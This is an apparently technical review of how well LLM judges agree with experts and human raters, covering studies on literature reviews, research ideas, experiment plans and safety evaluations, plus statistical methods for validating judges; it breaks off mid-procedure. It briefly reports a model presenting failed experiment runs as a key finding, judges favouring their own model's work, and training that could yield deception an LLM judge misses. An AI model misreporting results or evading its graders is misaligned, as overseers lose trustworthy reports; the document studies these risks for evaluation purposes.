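Many of these errors cancel out when the grader is used to rank models. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human professional's in 39.0% of comparisons and o4-mini's in 29.1%, a gap of about 10 points. Under the same assumptions, the grader would show a gap of about 7.5 points and rank the two models in the same order. It would need a little under twice as many comparisons as an expert to separate them equally clearly, but this is a minor drawback because an expert takes over an hour on each comparison.

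This only works if the grader's errors affect all systems alike. A grader that favoured one developer's models by eight points could reverse a ranking like this one, however many comparisons it made. The weaker agreement on OpenAI's stronger models is a reason to suspect such a bias. An evaluator would have to compare the grader's win rate for each system with the experts' to measure it.

The size of the gap can also mislead when experts almost always agree. On MKA, the grader's agreement with experts was only 3.6 percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other, a smaller gap than on GDPval. But the grader disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of verdicts, about 19 times the 0.2% on which two experts disagreed. At that rate, grading against a 71-criterion rubric would produce nearly three wrong verdicts. The grader's total scores still followed the experts' closely, with a correlation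 of 0.97.

Exam grades show the same contrast. GPT-5 matched the human assistants' kappa on German public law exams, but its grade differed from the instructor's by at least two points on a third of the scripts. An error of that size could decide whether a student near the pass mark of 4 passes.

A judge can also rank work fairly well while giving marks that are far too low. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven LLM judges marked student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants, 0.74, but its marks averaged 41 points below theirs. GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points below the assistants'. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks averaged 6 points below, but its correlation was the weakest, at 0.46. The judges used a slightly different rubric, which may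 explain part of the difference in marks. An instructor who wanted to find the best projects would do better with Opus 5.5, but would have to correct its marks before using them as grades.

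## How judges compare with researchers and safety specialists

When assessing research, LLM judges have often agreed with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but this is largely because experts agree so little. New work has no official answer to compare it with, and the few people who can assess it may be colleagues or competitors of the people who produced it.

### Literature reviews

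The largest comparison concerns literature reviews, which summarise the published work on a topic. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people who had written AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. These experts compared two drafts at a time, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one on five criteria. They could also call a tie or reject both. They made about 3,000 comparisons of drafts by people and nine AI systems. On overall usefulness, AI drafts won only 23% of the decisive comparisons with human ones.

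Qwen3-235B then judged 500 of the pairs, using a short prompt with the same five questions. The table shows how often it agreed with an expert on a pair, how often two experts agreed, and how closely its ranking of the ten sources of drafts matched the experts' ranking (Spearman's rank correlation). The judge got half credit for a pair when the expert had no preference.

| Criterion | Judge and expert | Two experts | Correlation of rankings |
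|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 59% | 83% | 0.55 |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 0.44 |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 0.47 |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 0.43 |
| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 0.47 |

Experts usually agreed on which draft was more useful, but they agreed much less often on which had the better structure, support or suggestions. The agreement rates are all multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from only a few dozen pairs of drafts that two experts graded.

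The judge made one very large error. Experts ranked the human drafts first on every criterion, while Qwen3-235B ranked them eighth out of ten on every criterion. This explains most of the low correlation. On overall usefulness, the two published rankings correlate at 0.64 with the human drafts included and 0.97 without them. (The table's 0.47 probably differs because it comes from the 500 sampled pairs.)

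Zhao and colleagues conclude that the judge could assess coverage moderately well but not synthesis, meaning how a review organises a field and identifies what is missing. Among the AI drafts alone, however, the rankings correlate less strongly on coverage (0.78) than on structure (0.98) or research suggestions (0.97). An evaluator could have used this judge's ranking to choose between AI systems, but would have got the wrong answer about whether AI had caught up with human researchers.

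The researchers suggest that Qwen3-235B mistook fluent, AI-like writing for quality. They did not test this, which they could have done by having an AI system rewrite the human drafts in its own style. The experts' written reasons show what they looked for instead. One expert compared two AI drafts on the brain's dopamine system and marked one down on coverage because it didn't explain that the field has no unified account of how the system works. A judge has to know the state of the field to notice that omission.

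Newer judges did better with the same short prompt. Their rankings on overall usefulness correlated with the experts' at 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On support for claims, however, GPT-5.4's correlation was only 0.37.

Worked examples improved the results further. For each pair, the researchers gave the judge similar pairs with the experts' verdicts, and research gaps taken from human-written reviews. Qwen3-235B's correlation on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.81 to 0.98 and GPT-5.4's from 0.77 to 0.95. Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen3-235B's correlation only to 0.63, about half the full gain.

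Some of this improvement may have come from a shortcut. The judge's main error was undervaluing human drafts, and the examples could have taught it that human-looking drafts tend to win. That would correct the ranking without helping the judge recognise a poor human draft. Zhao and colleagues raise the related worry that a judge trained on experts' preferences could favour mainstream academic styles and discourage unusual but valuable work.

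### Research ideas

A research proposal is harder to grade than a review because nobody yet knows whether the idea will work. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score 72 ideas for AI research on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness. The ideas came from six systems, which each generated one idea in each of 12 areas.

Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, while those of the weakest of the five judges, Qwen3.8-27B, correlated at 0.43. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with one another on every quality except soundness (whether the argument holds together).

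All six systems used GPT-6 Astra to generate their ideas, so the judge was scoring its own model's work. A correlation cannot show a general bias in favour of that work.

The study's main results allow a rough check, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored ideas from several models. On GPT-6 Astra's own ideas, its soundness scores averaged nearly 0.4 points higher than Opus 5.5's on a five-point scale. On ideas from Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, the two judges' averages were within 0.1 points of each other.

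On importance, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra gave scores about half a point higher than Opus 5.5 did, whichever of these models had generated the ideas. Self-preference on soundness is therefore plausible, but Opus 5.5 may instead be stricter with some kinds of writing. Liu and colleagues did not compare Opus 5.5 with the experts, so its scores don't show which explanation is right.

Soundness scores also depended on how detailed a proposal was. The researchers had an AI system expand short summaries of ideas into full plans without changing the central idea. For ideas from their multi-agent system, the two judges' average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08, although their importance scores fell slightly. If an evaluator compares a brief proposal with a detailed one, the scores will partly reflect the difference in detail.

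This could also have affected the comparison with experts. The experts saw each idea in its original format, and some systems may have written longer or more detailed proposals than others. If the experts and GPT-6 Astra both gave higher scores to more detailed proposals, their scores would correlate even if they disagreed about the ideas themselves.

Liu and colleagues also used later papers as a rough answer key for new ideas. They asked systems for ideas based only on older papers, then had both judges decide how closely the ideas matched 69 papers published later. For ideas from the team's single-agent system, GPT-6 Astra found the same or a closely related mechanism for 19% of the papers, while Opus 5.5 found one for only 7%. The judges differed greatly on what counted as a match, even with the later paper as a reference.

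### Research reports and experiment plans

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with experts on finished research reports. An automated system had produced the reports by taking research ideas, running small experiments and writing up the results. The team recruited 50 people online who had graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person read one pair of reports and chose the better one, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

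GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgments, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Because the experts disagreed so often, even a judge that sided with the majority on every pair would have agreed with individual experts on only 72% to 78% of judgments. GPT-5.5 sided with the majority on eight pairs out of ten. With so few pairs, its true rate of agreement with individual experts could be as low as 54% or as high as 80%, so the test does not show that it agrees with experts more than they agree with one another.

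Artiles and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to compare short descriptions of ideas instead of reports. Ideas from Gemini 3.1 Pro won 54% of their comparisons, and ideas built from random combinations of concepts won 41%. Ten human raters scored a smaller set of ideas and put the random ones slightly ahead of Gemini's, at 3.75 against 3.68. These results don't conflict, because the criteria differed and the gap between the human scores is tiny. But the earlier comparison with experts used reports, so it provides little evidence about how well GPT-5.5 judges ideas.

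*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) studied how well AI systems plan chemistry experiments. A simulator used one of 20 possible reaction mechanisms, and an AI system had five rounds of experiments to work out which one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted as judges, scoring the system's written reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of four steps, and the study averaged their scores. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently graded 60 pieces of reasoning on two of those steps. The table gives the rank correlations.

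| Step | Between experts | Judges and first expert | Judges and second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what each mechanism would do | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Designing an experiment to tell them apart | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

On predictions, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but they agreed less well on experiment design. Grading a prediction mainly involves checking whether it is specific about what each mechanism would do, while grading a design requires working out whether the proposed experiment would distinguish between the mechanisms.

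In one case, two AI systems had narrowed the possibilities to the same few mechanisms. One proposed running the reaction with very little starting material, which would slow it under one mechanism but not under two others. The other proposed adding some of the reaction's product, which had little to do with the difference it was meant to test. The judges correctly scored the second design lower, but their correlations with the experts suggest they often missed such distinctions.

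The evidence is limited because the margins of error for experiment design overlap and the two experts worked in the same laboratory as the researchers. Shared training may have raised the experts' agreement with each other, making that level of agreement harder for the judges to match. Averaging scores over six pieces of reasoning per AI system gave higher correlations between judges and experts: 0.58 and 0.82 for design, and 0.86 and 0.92 for prediction.

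This study also measured success without relying on anyone's opinion, by checking whether the experiments identified the right mechanism. Across ten AI systems, the judges' design scores correlated with this success rate at 0.92. But when Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the systems to work through the four steps explicitly, the judges gave all nine higher prediction scores even though their success rates did not clearly improve. The changes in success rate ranged from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.5, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

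### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded by hand how well models did its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

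Research reports are hard to grade from their text, as one error by GPT-6 Astra shows. It ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If a judge had been asked whether the report presented a clear finding, it would probably have passed the report. To catch the mistake, a grader has to check whether the experiment could have supported that finding, and may need to look at the runs.

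Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points lower on the hand-graded tasks.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Qwen3-235B made a similar error when it marked down the human literature reviews, although most of the AI drafts it favoured came from other models. Choosing a judge from a different model family may therefore not be enough when evaluators compare AI work with human work. They should also check the judge on some human work that experts have graded.

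### Safety evaluation

Safety evaluators test whether AI systems give dangerous help or behave badly, for instance by deceiving users. Some of these tests have a clear pass mark, while others depend on a specialist's opinion.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and measured their progress on public safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

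Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing benchmarks could measure. They cite Bowkis and others, who argue that automated research is more dangerous where success is hard to judge, because people can misjudge the work and miss an AI system's errors. A benchmark avoids relying on a person's opinion of each result, but if it uses an LLM judge to decide whether a reply is deceptive, the judge's errors still affect the score. Agents that repeatedly adjust a model to improve its score may then produce deceptive behaviour that the judge misses.

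The team also tested its methods on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, where the best method still made the model safer. Such checks are most useful when their graders do not share the first judge's weaknesses.

Validating a judge against specialists is a separate step, and it matters who the specialists are. The Gemini judge in the psychosis study agreed well with human raters, but those raters weren't clinicians. Their agreement shows the judge could apply the criteria much as other people did, but it doesn't show that clinicians would reach the same verdicts.

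The same distinction applies to tests of dangerous biological knowledge. A judge with a specialist's reference answer may be able to tell whether a reply contains a particular fact. The judge needs separate testing against biologists' verdicts on the much broader question of whether the reply would give someone meaningful help.

In reviews of model behaviour, serious misconduct may be so rare that a judge that never reports any would still agree with specialists on nearly all transcripts. Specialists who read only the transcripts the judge flagged can count its false alarms but not the cases it missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts helps, but if the judge missed misconduct in one of every 100, a sample of 300 would contain only about three cases.

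Developers often publish safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Before relying on an automated grader's result in a system card, a reader should look for the qualifications of the specialists it was compared with, how many items both they and the grader assessed, and separate rates for missed cases and false alarms. A statement that experts "reviewed" the grader does not provide this information.

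### When experts disagree

On ten pairs of research reports, GPT-5.5 agreed with experts 68% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Such low agreement between experts could make a judge look better or worse than it is, so the result can be interpreted in very different ways.

Under the assumptions of the earlier GDPval calculation (one right verdict per pair and independent mistakes), experts who agree 58% of the time would each be right 70% of the time:

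0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58

To agree with such experts 68% of the time, GPT-5.5 would have to be right 95% of the time:

(0.95 × 0.70) + (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.68

On these assumptions, the judge is far more accurate than any of the experts. But if neither report was better and the experts only had different tastes, the same 68% would mean GPT-5.5 shared the more common taste. If polished writing swayed both the experts and the judge, their agreement would be weak evidence about the quality of the research. The agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

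*LitReview Arena* shows that a judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with one another and still make a serious error. Qwen3-235B roughly matched the experts' own agreement on support for claims and slightly exceeded it on research suggestions. An evaluator who required only that match would have accepted it on both criteria. But on both, it ranked the human drafts eighth, while the experts ranked them first.

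The experts' disagreements partly cancelled out over many comparisons, so their combined ranking was more reliable than any one verdict. The judge, however, consistently favoured AI drafts, so collecting more of its verdicts would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

When experts rarely agree with each other, some disagreement between them and an LLM judge is expected, and another expert grading alone would also disagree with them at times. A judge may also be adequate for a limited purpose, such as choosing which AI-written reviews a researcher should read first. But matching experts who rarely agree is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, and it does not rule out a consistent bias.

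Evaluators can look for such a bias with tests that have a known answer. They can take a sound report, insert a flaw such as GPT-6 Astra's output limit, and see whether the judge's score falls. They can also give the judge a short and a detailed version of the same idea, or add human-written work to a set of AI drafts. Experts who disagree about which of two reports is better may still agree that an experiment could not support its conclusion. Rivalry is also less of a problem with an inserted flaw, because the evaluator knows it is there.

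## Whether a result from one field holds in another

Someone who wants to use an LLM judge in veterinary medicine or patent law will rarely find a published test from the same field, so they have to decide whether a result from another field applies. The kind of criterion being judged often matters more than the subject. Whether the result applies also depends on how far experts agree, what knowledge and language the work requires, how many of the judged answers are good, which systems wrote them, and which model acts as the judge.

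Published studies usually differ in several of these respects at once, which makes them hard to compare. For example, GPT-4 agreed slightly more often with dietitians than with psychologists, but the questions, answers and experts all differed.

### The same judges on three criteria

The best controlled evidence comes from a Microsoft Research paper, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), which kept the judges, answers and human raters the same and changed only the criterion. The 1,182 answers came from 27 AI systems and covered health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges (GPT-4, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) independently rated every answer.

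For "task quality", raters judged whether an answer met the requirements of the task, which they could check. For the other two criteria, which the researchers call subjective, they judged whether the language was grammatical and natural and whether the answer contained unsupported claims. The table gives the average correlations between individual raters.

| Criterion | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge's figure as a share of people's | Two judges |
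|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.530 |
| Natural language | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.356 |
| Unsupported claims | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.349 |

In all three subjects, judges reached 85% to 92% of the human level on task quality, but only 49% to 66% on the other criteria. Testing the judges on task quality in health answers would therefore have been a good guide to how well they rated task quality in finance answers, but a poor guide to how well they rated the language.

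On the two subjective criteria, the LLM judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. Someone without human ratings to compare against could easily have taken that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Calling the criterion on unsupported claims "subjective" is imprecise, since many such claims are either true or false. The judges had instructions not to look anything up, so some of that gap may come from missing knowledge.

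The 88% figure also depends on the measure. On weighted kappa, which is sensitive to differences in strictness, the judges reached 73% of the human level on task quality, and 52% and 56% on the other two criteria. The criteria rank in a similar order, but the judges are not close to the human level on any of them.

### Comparing judges and people with the same reference

These percentages are meaningful only because judges and people were measured in the same way. Any reasonable rater will correlate better with the average of several people's ratings than with one person's, because the average is more reliable. On task quality, the judges' correlation was 0.418 with individual raters but 0.519 with the average of all three. Two people correlated at 0.474, so comparing that figure with 0.519 would have wrongly put the judges above the human level.

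Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this with a matched reference:

1. Set one human rater aside.
2. Average the scores of the other two.
3. Compare both the judge and the rater who was set aside with that average.
4. Repeat with each rater set aside in turn, and average the results.

The researchers report the results as angles, which convert to correlations. On task quality, the judges' correlation with the two-person average was about 0.49, compared with 0.55 for the person set aside. For the judges and the person respectively, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.43 on natural language, and 0.29 and 0.44 on unsupported claims. The best single judge slightly outperformed the person on task quality, but no judge did on the other two criteria. Even the average of all five judges did worse than the person on those two, although an average of five has an advantage over one person.

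Many studies give only the judge's correlation with an average. A reader can estimate its correlation with a single person if the study also gives *r*, the average correlation between two people. With three raters:

correlation with one person ≈ correlation with the average × √((1 + 2r) / 3)

For task quality this gives 0.519 × √((1 + 2 × 0.474) / 3) = 0.418, which matches the measured figure.

### One judge on three tasks

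The adjustment changes how to read another study, which used the same judge on three tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people worked with a chatbot to recreate a target image, write to an employer about a job and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 graded the results. To check its grades, three people from the researchers' laboratory scored 54 results per task with the same rubric, without seeing GPT-5's scores.

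| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the average of three people | GPT-5 and one person (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.44 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.12 |
| Inventing acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.11 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, with averages across the three tasks of 0.301 for GPT-5 and 0.298 for people. But GPT-5 was compared with the average of three people, while people were compared with individuals. When adjusted for this difference, GPT-5's average falls to about 0.22. It did better than a person on the image task, which had a fixed target, and about half as well as a person on the two open-ended tasks.

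With 54 results per task, the margins of error are wide. The measured correlation was 0.171, but the true one could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so GPT-5 may not have done worse than a person at judging the messages. The fall from 0.575 is less likely to be chance. But the image task also differed from the others in using pictures, so the fixed target may not be the only reason GPT-5 did better on it.

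### Predicting the result from human ratings alone

If human ratings could show in advance which criteria suit a judge, an evaluator could save a lot of work. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with a measure of how varied the disagreement between raters is. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns the ratings contain:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²)

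Each λ is the amount of variation that follows one pattern. With three raters, d is 1 if their scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 3 if they vary equally and are unrelated. The value of d was about 2.1 for task quality in each of the three subjects, and between 2.3 and 2.5 for the other two criteria.

Across all nine combinations of criterion and subject, the judges' ratings tended to be further from the human ratings where d was higher (rank correlation 0.68), but there was no relationship among the six subjective combinations (−0.03). So d only distinguished task quality from the other two criteria. Because task quality was the only checkable criterion, some other feature of it could explain the result.

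The measure also adds little information beyond inter-rater agreement. If every pair of raters correlates at *r* and their scores vary equally, *d* equals 3 / (1 + 2*r*²). For task quality in health, *r* was 0.453, so the formula gives *d* = 2.13, close to the measured 2.10. The researchers found that inter-rater correlation predicted the judges' results about as well as *d* did, partly because disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can score. Low agreement between experts suggests that a judge may do badly, but it can't be used to predict how badly.

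### What training changed

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried to improve judges on a second set of answers, which gave health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The criteria were clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Fourteen untrained judges had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.12. The released data merge the ratings of 15 people into one score per answer, so nobody can tell how well two people would have agreed.

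The team trained three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse) on 5,683 human ratings. Before training, the judges' scores varied about a third as much as the human scores. After training, they varied slightly more than the human scores, but the judges' ranking of the answers moved only a little closer to the human ranking, with the average correlation rising from 0.08 to 0.13.

An evaluator also cannot assume that the benefit of training a judge will carry over from one field to another. Putting a few human-rated examples in the prompt raised Sarvam-M's correlation from 0.11 to 0.18 without training, which equalled the best trained version. Only versions that combined training with examples improved on all four criteria, and the team tried that combination on one model. In the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus*, by contrast, training on physicians' verdicts clearly improved agreement,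 perhaps because its criteria were narrow yes-or-no questions.

### Whether strong judges match people on subjective work

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, take a more favourable view of judges in subjective fields. In emotional support, the field they studied, they put the correlation between human raters at no more than about 0.45. They argue that such ratings are too unstable to serve as a standard, so evaluators should base their trust in an instrument on other evidence, such as consistent results from different judge models. As a group, their five judges reached a correlation of about 0.84, which they describe as at or above the human ceiling.

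That comparison has the same flaw as the unmatched ones above. It sets a group of judges against individual people, so most of the judges' apparent advantage comes from averaging. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, five people whose ratings correlate at 0.45 would reach a reliability of (5 × 0.45) / (1 + 4 × 0.45) = 0.80.

The 0.84 also measures how well the judges agree among themselves. Their scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with human ratings, and only 0.15 on a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. The human ratings came from supporters who assessed their own conversations without using the judges' rubric, so these correlations don't show that the judges were wrong. Huang and colleagues accept that their checks do not replace a human study with the same rubric.

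Better support for the argument comes from GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any judge in the Microsoft study. It agreed with researchers about new ideas roughly as well as the researchers agreed with one another. This result is convincing only if the judge and the experts were compared with the same reference. It also covers only one field, and in the Indian health data GPT-5.5 was barely better than the average judge.

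### What judges notice and how much it counts

Judges may disagree because they notice different things in an answer, or because they give the same things different weight. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 general datasets, both overall and on 87 features such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given feature. This figure leaves out two judges whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific.

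Agreement was much lower on some of the features that matter most in specialist work. When judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64% of the time on factual accuracy and 66% on whether the final answer was correct. An evaluator still has to check verdicts on these features against experts' judgments.

The right weights for the features also varied between datasets. Longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the features but fitted new weights to labels from the target dataset. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

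The gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels per dataset, which take a lot of expert time to produce. With only 32 labels, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse than without new weights.

The weights used to combine LLM judges' scores can carry over between two fields that share a standard. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) used practice conversations in which students advised someone about a tick bite, a child's vaccination or a school matter. Experts had rated each conversation from 1 to 5. Small judges built on Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Granite 4.1 scored features such as paraphrasing and empathy, and a statistical model combined those scores into a predicted rating.

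A model trained on two of the subjects predicted the experts' ratings in the third with an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for a model trained on the same subject. The difference remained when both models were trained on the same number of conversations. One judge's correlation also rose from 0.32 to 0.42 when it scored features based on the experts' own rating forms rather than general qualities such as clarity.

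The conditions favoured transfer because all the conversations were in German and came from one university, and the experts' forms asked about similar techniques. The measure was a rank correlation, so the predicted ratings could still have been too high or too low overall.

### Knowledge, language and place

An LLM judge may agree with human raters about equally often in two fields and still lack specialist knowledge, if the raters lack it too. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used GPT-5-nano to judge answers from online forums about engineering and cooking. On average, it agreed with human raters 71% of the time on engineering and 72% on cooking, while the raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking.

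The raters needed no expertise in either subject, and each subject had only 60 pairs of answers. Karouzos and colleagues noticed that automated judges often rated cooking advice written from an engineer's point of view as highly as advice that drew on kitchen practice. The study did not consult a cook, who might have disagreed with those ratings.

Language can change the result even when the subject stays the same. Four of the five judges in the Rwandan study matched clinicians' scores less closely in Kinyarwanda than in English. In the Microsoft study, judges agreed with one another more than with people in all eight languages, but the gap ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. These figures are imprecise because there were only 60 to 300 answers per language, but an evaluator still has little reason to assume that a result in one Indian language will hold in another.

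### The share of good answers

Because kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers, it can differ between two fields even when the judge is equally accurate in both. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If 90 of 100 answers are good, it agrees with the experts on 81 good answers and 8 bad ones. Chance alone would produce 76.4% agreement, so kappa is:

(0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53

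If only half the answers are good, the same calculation gives 0.70.

| Measure | Half the answers are good | 90% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 85% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of rejected answers that were good | 11% | 53% |

Youden's J, in the third row, is the same in both fields, although someone who compared only the kappas might conclude that the judge was worse in the second. J is a rescaled version of the balanced accuracy that Collot and colleagues recommend. The last row matters more to someone who reviews the rejected work. When most answers are good, over half of this judge's rejections are mistakes, so the same judge creates much more unnecessary work per rejection.

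A judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same only if the answers are equally hard to judge. A better AI system may make fewer but subtler errors, which would lower the judge's specificity. The experts' own kappa also depends on the share of good answers, so an evaluator should compare it with the judge's kappa on the same items.

### New systems and new judge models

A judge's agreement with human raters may also depend on which system it is scoring. In Morabito and colleagues' study, GPT-5's scores correlated with the human average at 0.48 for work done with Claude models but only 0.18 for work done with GPT models. It scored the GPT work 0.33 points above the human raters and the Claude work 0.15 points above. The samples were so small that both differences could be due to chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own model family. An evaluator therefore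 has to check the particular judge and systems involved.

A correction fitted to a judge's scores in one field can also fail in another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 judges, mostly small open models, for the probability that an answer was correct. The answers came from eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarisation. The researchers fitted a correction on one task so that the stated probabilities matched how often answers were correct, then applied it to another.

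The correction borrowed from another task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for a correction fitted to 16 labels from the new task. The two corrections also differed in form, which may explain part of the gap. Similar tasks were hard to identify in advance. The difference between two tasks in their share of correct answers correlated only weakly with how badly a correction failed (0.25, with a margin of error that included zero), and the correlation fell to 0.09 for answers from a second AI system.

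Changing the judge model calls for a new test even within one field. On the German law cases, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human graders far less than GPT-5 did when both had full guidance. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats accuracy, sensitivity to the order and length of answers, and errors shared with other judges as separate parts of reliability. A new model could improve on one of these and get worse on another.

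### What to carry over and what to measure again

| Finding from another field | Use in a new field |
|---|---|
| Judges do better on narrow, checkable criteria than on broad or subjective ones | Starting assumption |
| Expert-written criteria and examples usually help | Starting assumption, but compare results with and without them |
| Agreement between judges does not show that they agree with experts | Starting assumption |
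| The weight each criterion deserves | Starting assumption only if experts in both fields use a similar standard |
| How far experts agree on a criterion | Measure again |
| How closely a judge agrees with experts | Measure again for each criterion and language |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Measure again, especially if the systems or the difficulty of the work have changed |
| A judge's strictness, and any correction for it | Measure again |
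| Any result from a different judge model | Measure again |

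## Testing a judge on a small expert sample

Before relying on a judge in a new field, an evaluator has to test it on a validation sample, a set of answers that both the experts and the judge have labelled. When expert time is scarce, this sample will be small. A small sample can show that a judge is not far worse than an expert, but it can rarely show that the two are equally good.

### Setting up the test

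1. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and settings. Any answers that helped to revise the prompt have to stay out of the sample, as they did in the Mayo Clinic's test.
2. Draw answers at random from the work the judge will grade. Collot and colleagues recommend including answers from several AI systems, because a judge may treat each system differently. If one patient or case produced many answers, take only one, since answers about the same case tend to share the same problems.
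3. Have at least three experts label the answers on each criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts or one another's.
4. Write down the pass mark for each criterion, including how far below the experts the judge may fall.
5. Run the judge and compare it with the experts one criterion at a time.

At five minutes an answer, three experts need 25 hours in total to label 100 answers.

An evaluator who tests several judges and keeps the one with the highest score should expect to pick the wrong one sometimes. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices between three judges, each tested on 800 labelled answers. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that was best at ranking AI systems in 75% of the simulations, compared with 71% for macro F1 and 68% for percentage agreement. The chosen judge's score will also be slightly too high, because it was chosen partly by luck. The evaluator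 can check the score on a few newly labelled answers.

### What 100 answers can show

Suppose a judge agrees with an expert on 80 of 100 answers, while experts in the field agree with one another 85% of the time. The margin of error on the judge's figure is:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.078

The judge's true rate of agreement could therefore be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. That range includes the experts' 85% but also rates well below it, so the sample cannot show whether the judge matches the experts or falls short of them. If the experts' 85% comes from the same 100 answers, it also has a margin of about seven points.

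About 250 answers would reduce the judge's margin of error to five points. Even then, the test would detect a true shortfall of five points only about half the time. Few evaluators can obtain a much larger sample, so formal tests usually check whether the judge is worse than an expert by more than a stated allowance, which is an easier question.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a judge can replace a human rater. It compares the judge and one expert with the same reference, the remaining experts. The test needs at least three experts and 30 answers per expert, and 50 to 100 answers are usually enough. It has five steps:

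1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the expert left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining experts' scores instead.
3. Calculate ρ(judge), the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well as the expert, and ρ(expert), the share on which the expert did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
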